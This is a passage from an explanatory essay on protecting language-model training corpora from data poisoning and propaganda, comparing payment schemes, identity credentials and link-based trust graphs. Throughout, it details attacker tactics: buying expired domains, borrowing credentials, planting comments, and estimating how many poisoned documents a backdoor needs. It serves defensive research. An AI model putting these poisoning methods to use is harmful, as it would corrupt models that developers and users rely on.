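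Spreading a claim takes more documents than planting a backdoor if many honest pages cover the same subject, so a charge per page would cost a propagandist more than a backdoor attacker. At $1 each, the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles in 2024 would have cost $3.6 million. That might stop a small group, but probably not a government. Honest newspapers would also have to pay the same rate.

The bills change if the charge falls on domains or comments. These prices are invented too.

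| Charge | Attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus | Honest users |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per page | $250 if every page passes the filters, or $20,000 at the average rate | $50,000 for an archive of 50,000 pages |
| $10 per domain per year | $10 on one domain, or $2,500 on 250 domains | $10 for the same archive |
| $1 per comment | About $6,300, because few comments reach the corpus | $1 for every comment a reader posts |

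Website owners already pay something like the second charge when they register a domain. It places little burden on the archive, but it hardly affects an attacker who can put all 250 documents on one site. It would matter more if corpus builders counted domains. Carlini and colleagues mention one such rule, which is to trust a captioned image only if it appears on many different websites. If a similar rule for claims required 100 sites, planting a claim would cost $1,000 at $10 per domain. The rule would also exclude every true story that only one local newspaper had covered.

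Charging for comments would make the attacker pay for about 25 comments for each one that gets into the corpus. But website owners would have to collect the money, and they gain nothing from a cleaner training corpus. Many readers would also stop commenting.

Charging repeatedly, as Margolin and Levine recommend for identities, works badly for crawled training data. A crawl keeps its copy of a page permanently, so an attacker can take the page down and stop paying as soon as the crawler has visited, while an honest archive has to keep paying to stay online.

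More fundamentally, honest publishers have little reason to pay. Ordinary email senders, like spammers, want their messages to arrive, but most people who publish a web page gain nothing when a company trains a model on it, and some block crawlers to prevent it. Attackers do want their text in the corpus, so a developer who accepted only pages whose publishers had paid would probably end up with a higher share of planted text than the open web has.

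### Buying old names

An attacker who worries that a new domain might attract suspicion can buy an old one, and the $60 estimate from Carlini and colleagues shows how little that can cost. On the day one of the datasets they studied was released, anyone could have bought the expired domains behind 0.1% of its 747 million images for less than $1,000, or roughly an eighth of a cent for each of about 750,000 images.

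A charge per domain has this weakness whenever one name covers many pages. Even when buying an expired domain affects only later crawls, the buyer gets the old site's age, its incoming links and any reputation it had. Attackers have long bought expired domains for this reason, including some that had belonged to closed banks. A scheme that charged more for new domains or gave old ones extra weight would make expired domains even more attractive.

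Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed owners and begun to serve different images. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. As part of the search, they used public registration records to look up when each domain was last bought. A corpus builder could do the same and treat any domain with a new owner as a new domain.

### What an identity check can prove

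Exempting honest publishers from a charge requires knowing who they are. Identity binding is meant to establish this, but the term covers several kinds of proof, and most of them don't limit how many identities one person can have.

| What the check shows | What a page would carry | Who vouches for it | Does it limit numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity: the same source as before | A signature made with the site's key | Nobody, or the domain registry | No |
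| Accountability: a known organisation is responsible | A signature whose key appears in a register of publishers | The registrar | Only if registration is hard to get |
| Uniqueness: a distinct person | A proof based on a one-per-person credential | The credential's issuer | Yes |

When a site signs its articles, a crawler can check that today's text comes from the same key-holder as last year's. Signed content credentials also record who made a file and how it has changed since. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025) argue that AI systems need verifiable chains of trust that begin with their input data. They suggest starting with existing web standards for digital identifiers and credentials.

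Signatures would help against takeovers. Somebody who buys a lapsed domain doesn't get the previous owner's key, so a crawler would detect the change. But one person can create separate keys for 500 sites as easily as a key for one.

Ordinary editing also causes problems. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in a 2018 dataset with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, presumably because site owners had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A news page would also fail an exact-match test if it gained a new advert. The signature would therefore have to cover only the article's text, and the publisher would have to sign again after each correction.

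A register of publishers would also link the key to a responsible organisation. Tertulino and colleagues tested a scheme of this kind in their hospital experiments. A licensing board or similar body checks each hospital's documents and signs a credential with an expiry date, and the system accepts model updates only from credential holders. This kept out every fake hospital. Even when fakes made up 60% of those trying to take part, the shared model performed as well as it had with no attack.

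The credential check controlled who could contribute but not what they sent, so it did not protect against real hospitals that reversed the outcomes in their own records. To stop those as well, the researchers had to combine the check with a rule that takes the median of each parameter across hospitals, so that a few extreme updates can't pull the result far.

The hospital scheme limits the number of identities because hospital licences are scarce. A publisher register would not limit them in the same way, since registering fifteen publishing companies is not much harder than registering one. It could still distinguish a long-established Slovak newspaper called *Pravda* from the Pravda network, which a blocklist may have failed to do.

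### One credential per person

Only a check for uniqueness directly limits how many identities one person can hold. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe how such a check could work without revealing who anyone is. They think the usual barriers are failing because AI systems can solve the puzzles websites use to block bots, phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to collect, and paid accounts burden poorer users while doing little to stop the most profitable abuse.

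A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, by providing evidence that depends at some point on the physical world, like a passport or a visit in person. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given the person a credential, issues one, and keeps as little information as possible. The credential is stored on the person's phone or computer. It expires, or its holder has to confirm it from time to time, which makes a stolen or resold credential less useful.

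When the holder later signs up for a service, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The service learns that the user holds a valid credential, but not which one. The holder gets a separate pseudonym for each service, so two services can't tell that they have the same user, even if they and the issuer share all their records.

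One way to do this gives each holder a secret number $s$, which the issuer signs without seeing. If a service named $v$ allows $k$ accounts per credential, the holder's pseudonyms there are

$$P_i=\operatorname{hash}(s\,|\,v\,|\,i),\qquad i=1,\dots,k.$$

The proof shows that $P_i$ comes from a signed secret and a permitted value of $i$. With $k=3$, a fourth account would have to reuse one of the first three pseudonyms, and the service would notice. Another service uses a different $v$, so a person's pseudonyms at the two services look unrelated.

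Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single body can shut a person out, and they would limit each person to one credential per issuer. A forum that accepted five issuers and allowed three accounts per credential would let one person open up to 15 accounts. Opening 500 accounts would take at least 34 people. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. At one comment per account, sending that many under the same limits would have taken about 1.2 million people.

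Limits like these could protect some sources of training text. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't time a bad edit. They estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, as long as the attacker has no Sybil accounts to restore the edit after an editor removes it. Personhood credentials would make those accounts harder to get.

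Such schemes already exist. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential, for example. World, a large private project, verifies people with a biometric scanner called the Orb. The foundation behind it raised $52.5 million in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's strongest proof, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb. In September, World released an open-source toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs, for uses such as age checks (McConvey, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, 2026). In October, it launched tools for banks and for verifying AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

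In all these uses, a service can ask a person for a proof on the spot. A crawler only collects pages, so the author would have to attach the proof in advance. The privacy rules would then be a problem for the corpus builder. If each website counts as a separate service, one person with 500 sites has 500 unrelated pseudonyms, and the builder can't tell that they belong to the same person.

The builder could instead count as the service, so that all 500 sites carried the same pseudonym and the builder could limit how much text it took from their author. But anyone else who read the pages could connect everything the author had published, including an anonymous blog. Encrypting the pseudonym for the builder would hide it from other readers, but authors would have to trust the builder with a list of everything they had written.

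### Borrowed credentials and missing writers

People can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify any number of accounts, where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. Limiting the number of accounts per credential on each service makes a loan less valuable, and regular re-checks make it shorter. They argue this from incentives and offer no measurements of how well these measures work.

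Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would lend a credential for $20 and a corpus builder accepted ten documents per person. Planting the 250 documents would then take 25 people and cost $500, compared with $250 at $1 a page, and an honest blogger would pay nothing.

This limit would again hurt the honest archive, which would need 5,000 authors to get all its 50,000 pages accepted. If it has had 200 writers, each wrote 250 pages on average, so the builder would have to allow 250 documents per person. One attacker could then plant a backdoor with a single credential. Laurie and Clayton found the same problem with email, where any limit loose enough for busy honest users left room for the attacker.

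A credential also provides no information about the text itself. A verified person can publish falsehoods, including ones written by a language model. Adler and colleagues reply that a false post from one verified account is less likely to go viral without support from other accounts that seem independent. That makes sense on social media, where people can see who agrees. But in pretraining, a model learns from each document whether or not anyone has endorsed it, so a single author can do more damage.

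Governments can get around a per-person limit by using real people. According to Adler and colleagues, operators of fake personas have sometimes paid workers in low-wage countries to run them. Newspapers that print a government's scripts have real staff, all of whom could get credentials. A government that issues credentials could also issue false ones. If there were several issuers, a corpus builder could reject a dishonest one, but honest people who relied on that issuer would lose their credentials too.

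The people most likely to lack a credential are often those whose writing is hardest to replace. About 850 million people have no official identification, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues answer that pseudonyms protect people who get a credential, and that exclusion is less likely if services keep credentials optional. Even an optional credential could do harm if it gave text more weight in a corpus. State media under editorial control supply about one in ten of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition. If all of those outlets and nobody else had credentials, and the corpus builder gave other pages half weight, the outlets' share would rise to nearly one in five.

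Old text has no credentials, and many of its authors can't or won't add them now because they are dead, untraceable or no longer interested. The crawl date is a partial substitute, since an attacker can't insert a new page into a finished crawl. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2015, for example, can't belong to a campaign that began in 2024. But it could belong to an earlier campaign, and it doesn't cover anything that happened after 2015.

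### Weighting text by its credentials

A corpus builder could keep text that has no credential and count it for less. Call its weight $w$, and let text with a credential have a weight of 1. Let $m_c$ and $m_u$ be the numbers of planted documents with and without credentials, and $h_c$ and $h_u$ the same for honest documents on the question. Under frequency matching, the planted claim gets a share of

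$$\frac{m_c+w\,m_u}{m_c+w\,m_u+h_c+w\,h_u}.$$

The table takes 250 planted documents, 50 honest ones and $w=0.1$.

| Honest documents with a credential | Planted documents with a credential | Planted claim's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83% |
| 10 | 0 | 64% |
| 25 | 0 | 48% |
| 50 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 25 | 77% |

Any such scheme starts with nobody holding a credential, as in the first row. The weights then cancel out, and the planted claim gets the same 83% as with no weighting. The scheme becomes useful as honest authors join, but the last row shows that an attacker could undo much of the benefit by borrowing credentials for 25 documents. At ten documents per person and $20 per loan, that would take three people and cost only $60.

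Weighting affects a backdoor differently, because no honest text uses the trigger phrase. If the builder kept a random tenth of the documents without credentials, about 25 of the 250 planted ones would remain. That is probably too few, since 100 weren't enough in the experiments, and the attacker would have to plant 2,500 for about 250 to remain. But the builder would also lose nine tenths of the honest text without credentials, and at first almost all the text on the web would lack them.

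Repeating documents that have credentials would avoid that loss, and developers already repeat text they rate highly. But repetition could also help an attacker who has credentials. If the model trained on each of these documents four times, 63 planted ones might have the same effect as 250 seen once. Nobody has tested whether repeated copies have as much effect as distinct documents.

Back's use of Hashcash suggests a more modest role for credentials, in which they only exempt good text from a crude filter. For example, a credential from a recognised publisher could have exempted an exiled journalist's report from Tilde's topic filter, and text without one would have been filtered as before. The builder would still have to choose which publishers to recognise, because a propagandist can register as a publisher too.

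## Trust graphs: proofs, field tests and use on web links

Trust graphs are networks whose links record who vouches for, knows or cites whom. They rely on the fact that an attacker can create names at almost no cost, but has to earn, buy or obtain by deception each link from an honest participant. For example, somebody who owns 500 websites can link them all to one another in an afternoon, but can't make an established newspaper link to any of them.

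For web text, links also have a practical advantage over puzzles and credentials because they already exist. Authors don't have to solve or sign anything, and a crawl archive that stores each page's full HTML preserves its links even if the author has since died.

### How fake pages raise a score

The best-known way to turn links into a score is PageRank, which Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, invented to rank search results. It models a reader who usually follows a random link on each page but, with some probability ε, often 15%, jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it.

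Suppose the web has three pages. A and B are honest and link only to each other. T belongs to an attacker and has no links in or out, so a reader who lands there stays until the next jump. Each page gets a third of the reader's time.

The attacker now adds two fake pages that link to T. The reader can reach a fake only by jumping, so each fake gets 0.15/5, or 3%, of the time. T's share $x$ is

$$x=\frac{0.15}{5}+0.85\,(x+2\times 0.03),$$

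which gives $x=0.54$.

| Page | Random jumps, no fakes | Random jumps, two fakes | Jumps only to A, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 20% | 54% |
| B | 33% | 20% | 46% |
| T | 33% | 54% | 0% |
| Each fake | – | 3% | 0% |

T has gone from a three-way tie to more than half the total without a link from anyone honest. With $k$ fakes, its share is $(1+0.85k)/(3+k)$, or about 83% when $k=100$. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that such attacks work in practice, and adds that spam had made HITS, another early ranking method, unusable by 2007.

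The last column shows personalised PageRank, in which the reader always jumps back to the same page, here A. No path leads from A to T, so T scores zero however many fakes it has.

### Why a score needs a starting point

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric score can be Sybil-proof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are, as with ordinary PageRank.

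To see why, suppose the attacker copies the whole web, page for page and link for link. A symmetric score has to give each copy the same value as its original, so the attacker owns a page that ties for first place. Farach-Colton and colleagues use the same argument to show that a ranking without any trusted pages can't resist spam.

The attacker may not need a full replica, which would take a lot of work to build. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric score is vulnerable even if the attacker can add only one identity.

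A trusted starting point breaks the tie, because the walk begins in the original web and reaches the replica only if somebody in the original links to it. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores that follow paths or flows of trust from one participant are Sybil-proof. Suppose a reader trusts Ann with 5 units and Ben with 3, and each of them trusts Mallory with 2. If each link can carry only that much trust, at most 4 units reach Mallory. If Mallory creates a thousand fakes, none of them can score more than 4, because any trust that reaches them has to pass through the same two links from Ann and Ben.

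(Mallory may still be able to overtake a rival by withdrawing trust that the rival's score depended on. Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, as safe against this too. It uses the shortest chain of trust from the reader, so anyone whose chain runs through Mallory already ranks below Mallory.)

However, each of the thousand fakes can score 4. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues point out in *SybilLimit* that some earlier reputation systems also let every fake reach the attacker's own rating. This gap would be serious in a training corpus, where each document adds to the total, so a useful defence there has to limit the fakes' combined score.

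### A limit on fakes per link

SybilLimit improves on *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), an earlier protocol for peer-to-peer networks. Both start from a social network in which users list people they know well, such as colleagues and relatives. A link between an honest user and a fake identity is called an attack edge. If an attacker fools an honest user, the protocol lets that user share a link with only one of the attacker's identities, so the number of attack edges depends on how many people the attacker fools, not on how many identities the attacker creates.

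Suppose Mallory has 10,000 fakes and has fooled five people into linking to one fake each. Cutting those five links would separate all the fakes from everyone else. A group of 10,000 honest people would rarely have so few links to the rest of the network. Searching for such cuts directly would require a map of the whole network and far too much computation, so the protocols use random walks instead.

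A walk that starts from an honest user and follows random links will seldom enter the fake region, because few links, called attack edges, connect honest users to fake ones. With $n$ honest users, $g$ attack edges and a walk of $l$ steps, the chance that the walk crosses an attack edge is at most $gl/n$. For a million honest users, 5,000 attack edges and 20 steps, this bound is 10%.

The walks also have to be long enough to reach every part of the honest network. In a fast-mixing network, a walk forgets where it started within a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, so its last link is close to a random pick from the whole network. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of these defences, explain how this gives a test. The verifier and the newcomer each pick $\sqrt{m}$ links at random from a network with $m$ links, and the verifier accepts the newcomer if they have picked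 any link in common. With 10,000 links, each picks 100, and the chance of a match is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Repeating the test makes this almost certain. A newcomer in a completely separate network can never match, and a fake can match only through walks that cross an attack edge.

SybilGuard adds a rule to stop Mallory from sending thousands of walks across the same edge. Each user decides in advance which link a walk will leave by, based on the link it arrived on, so two walks that arrive along the same link follow the same path from then on. All the walks from Mallory's fakes that cross the same attack edge therefore merge, and differ only in how many steps they have left. SybilGuard needs walks of 2,000 steps in a network of a million users, which limits Mallory to at most 2,000 fakes per attack edge. SybilLimit replaces each long walk with many short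 ones, which cuts the number to about ten.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge, in theory | Order $\sqrt{n}\log n$ | Order $\log n$ |
| Fakes accepted per attack edge, with a million honest users | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges beyond which the limit fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest users | 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

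The last row follows from the second, since 500 edges at 2,000 fakes each allow a million fakes. Under the vouching Douceur analysed, a few accepted fakes could admit any number of others, but here fakes gain nothing by vouching for one another, because their walks must still leave through the same attack edges.

Yu and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can push the number of accepted fakes per attack edge towards zero, so SybilLimit is within a factor of $\log n$ of the best possible. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) accept that some fakes will always get in and design a reputation system to tolerate them rather than exclude them.

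SybilGuard offers another way to tolerate fake users. It sorts the users it accepts into groups, and at most $g$ of these groups contain fakes. Somebody who wants an unsigned file can ask one user from each of $2g+1$ groups and take the majority answer. With five attack edges, they would ask eleven users, at least six of whom are honest. As in Bazzi and Konjevod's location test, they don't have to know which ones are bad.

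### When honest strangers look like fakes

These guarantees assume that attack edges are rare and that the honest part of the network mixes fast. Yu and colleagues tested the second assumption on networks of up to nearly a million people from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough.

Later studies were less encouraging, and Alvisi and colleagues conclude that social networks don't seem to mix fast. SybilLimit and similar protocols get around this partly by first removing everyone with fewer than five links, and repeating until everyone left has at least five. This step, which in effect treats everyone it removes as fake, removed 86% of the 92,117 members of a network of Wikipedia editors and 36% of the members of a Facebook network.

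Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, found a deeper problem. They ran SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other schemes on an artificial network of two honest communities, each with 256 members and with few links between them. Starting from a trusted member of one community, the four schemes ordered the members within each community differently, but all ranked the trusted member's community above the other. The schemes were detecting communities, so they ranked honest members of the other community low for the same reason they rank fakes low, which is that few links connect them to the trusted member's community.

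The researchers then attached 256 fakes to a network of 512 honest users with 40 links. They rearranged the honest links step by step until only five connected the two halves of the honest network. The fakes then had more links to the honest users than the two halves had to each other. Accuracy, the chance that a random fake ranks below a random honest user, fell close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. Across eight real networks, accuracy and the strength of community structure had a correlation of −0.81.

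If the schemes find communities, ordinary community-detection software might work just as well. Viswanath and colleagues tried one such program and got comparable results. But Alvisi and colleagues built an attack that defeats it with two attack edges. The attacker arranges the fakes in a long chain, links each to the two before it and the two after it, and connects the front of the chain to one honest user. The program then admits every fake.

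Alvisi and colleagues suggest giving each honest user a list of the most trustworthy people nearby, instead of trying to judge everyone. They rank people by personalised PageRank, dividing each score by the person's number of links so that a fake can't rise just by having many. They proved that if a community mixes fast internally and has few enough links to the outside, the top of the list for almost any member consists almost entirely of other members.

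### Fake accounts with real friends

All of these schemes rely on fakes clustering together behind a few attack edges. In 2011, Yang, Wilson and colleagues checked this in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, using data from Renren, a Chinese social network, that included 560,000 fake accounts the company had caught. The fakes had blended into the network like normal users instead of forming tight communities, and very few had links to other fakes. The attackers had created most of those links without knowing it.

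The mathematics is still correct, but this makes it nearly useless. Suppose each fake has 50 real friends. A thousand fakes then have 50,000 attack edges, and at ten fakes per edge SybilLimit's guarantee would allow 500,000 fakes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the existing defences were unlikely to succeed on the social networks of the time.

Social networks are an easy target because real people accept friend requests from strangers. *Íntegro* (2017) notes that simple social tricks are enough to befriend real users in large numbers. SybilGuard's designers anticipated this and required links to join people who trust each other not to launch an attack, a much stricter condition than friendship on a website.

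In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues deployed SybilRank, which uses a trust graph, on the Spanish social network Tuenti. SybilRank spreads trust from known honest users by random walks, which it stops early so that little trust reaches fake accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension. By comparison, only about 5% of the user-reported accounts that staff inspected were fake.

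The two findings are compatible because the 90% is the share of flagged accounts that were fake. It doesn't measure how many fakes had enough real friends to rank too high for SybilRank to flag. A list of mostly fake accounts is valuable to a company with a limited number of inspectors, even if the list is incomplete.

Boshmaf (2016) reports that a later system, Íntegro, reached up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. A precision of 90% can't rise tenfold, so precision must have been measured on different parts of the ranking in the two deployments, or the fakes must have been different. Íntegro first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, then gives less weight to those users' links. The prediction only has to be better than chance to help. A similar rule for the web would give less weight to links from pages that anyone can edit.

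More recent systems learn to recognise fake accounts from examples. In *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, Heeb, Plesner and Wattenhofer (2024) trained a neural network called SybilGAT on a small part of a social network. They then applied it to the rest, giving it the true labels of only 5% of the accounts there. SybilGAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and it outperformed older methods, especially when there were many attack edges. They also ran it on a Twitter network of 269,000 accounts. They argue that links between accounts are now the most reliable evidence, because AI can produce convincing profiles, pictures and posts.

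That argument applies equally to websites, but Heeb and colleagues mostly used partly artificial networks in their tests. They also assumed that fakes form a tightly linked region of their own, which isn't what Yang and colleagues found on Renren.

These methods also tend to miss new accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) explains that real and fake users look different in the graph only after they have made a reasonable share of their connections. One answer is to track whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Heeb and colleagues describe a system that does this and can detect fakes before anyone has accepted a request, with an accuracy of about 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

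### From friendships to web links

Anyone can link to a web page without its owner's consent, so the web has no equivalent of friend requests to monitor. Fake pages can link to the BBC any number of times, so a link counts as an attack edge only if it runs from an honest page to a fake one.

In 2004 Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank to deal with spam in search results. People check a small set of pages by hand, and trust spreads from those pages along their links, as in personalised PageRank with many starting pages. The method depends on good pages rarely linking to bad ones.

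A corpus builder could use such scores to weight each page. OpenAI's Reddit filter for WebText was a cruder version. It counted every account's vote equally, so it had no trusted starting point.

With a trusted start, the attacker's total has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of fake pages. Suppose an honest page $u$ has a score of $x_u$ and $d_u$ links, one of which leads to the attacker. A reader who follows it may never find a link back out, as Farach-Colton and colleagues point out, but leaves at the next jump. All the attacker's pages together therefore score at most

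$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\sum_{u}\frac{x_u}{d_u},$$

where the sum runs over the attack edges. With ε at 15%, the factor in front is about 5.7.

Links from Wikipedia and news sites to Pravda network pages are attack edges of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 Wikipedia articles each contain one such link. Each article has 20 times the trust of an average page and 100 links, so its link to the network passes on 0.2 of an average page's trust. The network's total trust is then at most $5.7\times 1{,}000\times 0.2$, or about that of 1,100 average pages. If the network had 40,000 pages in the crawl, adding another 40,000 would not raise this limit.

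This severely reduces the weight of a propaganda campaign, but it is much less of an obstacle to somebody planting a backdoor. At these rates, each link provides as much weight as about 1.1 average pages, so around 220 links would be enough to give 250 poisoned documents full weight.

Links also influence how much of a site a crawler collects. Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality and uses the ranking to help decide what to crawl. The score of a domain $v$ is

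$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(u,v)},$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from $u$ to $v$. A domain that links directly to $v$ adds 1, and a domain two steps away adds ½.

Harmonic centrality is symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to it. If the crawler has found a thousand fake domains that link to a target, they add 1,000 to the target's score. A single link from a famous site can add far more. If ten million domains link to Wikipedia, one link from Wikipedia to a new site puts them all within two steps of that site and adds up to five million to its score. The 190 or so sites that investigators first found in the Pravda network could add only about 190 to the score of one of those sites by linking directly to it.

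So one careless citation could help a propaganda site more than a large set of fake domains. New links from well-known sites would explain why the crawler began to collect more pages from the English-language Pravda site, but DFRLab attributes part of the increase to the site's own set-up, including its sitemap and a robots.txt file, which specifies which pages crawlers may visit. DFRLab didn't measure how much the links and the set-up each contributed.

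### What a link doesn't show

A journalist who exposes a Pravda story may link to it as evidence, and Wikipedia's editors may cite a propaganda site in an article about propaganda. A link-based score counts both links as support for the site. DFRLab avoids this by putting brackets around the dot in the site's address so it doesn't work as a link, but most writers don't do this.

Some trust graphs don't have this ambiguity. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) describes systems in which each link is a user's explicit statement that another user is trustworthy, which web links were never meant to be. A corpus builder could have a language model read the sentence around each link and ignore hostile links, although smaller models proved unreliable at this in the propaganda study described earlier.

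Wikipedia labels its outgoing links "nofollow", a request that search engines not count them as endorsements. A builder who excluded these links would remove the attack edges from Wikipedia to the Pravda network. But the builder would also lose Wikipedia's links to the newspapers, journals and archives it relies on, which are some of the most carefully chosen links on the web.

An attacker can get around the defence by posting comments. A comment planted on a newspaper's website is part of the newspaper's page, so it inherits the page's trust without any attack edge. Few comments survive the usual filters, but weighting by links would give the remaining ones more weight than they have now, and far more than the same words would have on the attacker's own site. The builder would have to separate comments from articles before applying the scores. Links in comments would also have to be separated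 from links in articles, since anyone who can post a comment can create an attack edge.

Buying a lapsed domain has a similar effect, because the old site's incoming links come with it. Farach-Colton and colleagues include such purchases in their model, where the spammer can create pages for free but has to pay to take over existing ones. They measure a ranking's resistance by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{cost of the pages taken over}}{\text{share of the total score gained}}.$$

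No ranking does well on this measure unless someone looks for spam, because some valuable pages will be cheap to take over. The method therefore also calculates how useful each page would be to a spammer, so that the ranking's operators know which pages to watch. For a training corpus, those would be well-linked sites, where a change of owner is worth checking by hand.

Any scheme based on links puts new sites at a disadvantage. A local paper and a propaganda site that both opened last month may have no incoming links, so the scheme can't tell them apart and will discount both.

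Sites in smaller languages face the problem that Viswanath and colleagues found between honest communities. If independent Belarusian sites have five links from the English-language pages where trust starts, and a propaganda network has collected 40, the trust score will probably favour the network. Removing sites with fewer than five links, as SybilLimit does with people, would worsen the problem.

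Alvisi and colleagues propose local lists, and a similar remedy here would be to choose separate starting pages for each language. A reader who starts from a few reliable Belarusian sites will find others like them. But somebody has to pick those sites, and the choice largely decides the result. In the five-page web above, starting at T instead of A would give T 100% of the score.

In theory, nobody can spam a ranking that counts only pages people have checked, but such a ranking leaves out nearly the whole web. Farach-Colton and colleagues treat this loss as a second quantity, distortion, which a good ranking has to keep low while resisting spam. They found that every well-studied method did badly on spam resistance, distortion or both.

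They then analysed Min-PPR, a version of PageRank that they say Google used. It calculates a personalised ranking from each of several starting pages and gives each page the lowest of its scores. They proved that Min-PPR has low distortion and high resistance to spam if the web mixes fast. It also limits the power of whoever picks the starting pages, because one corrupt choice can't lift a page that scores low from the other starting pages. But a good Belarusian site also scores low if only the Belarusian starting page leads to it.

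Even a careful and honest choice of starting pages can go wrong where a government controls most of the press. The obvious choices in a language are old, well-known sites with many links from real organisations, and in some countries the state owns most of the news sites that fit that description.
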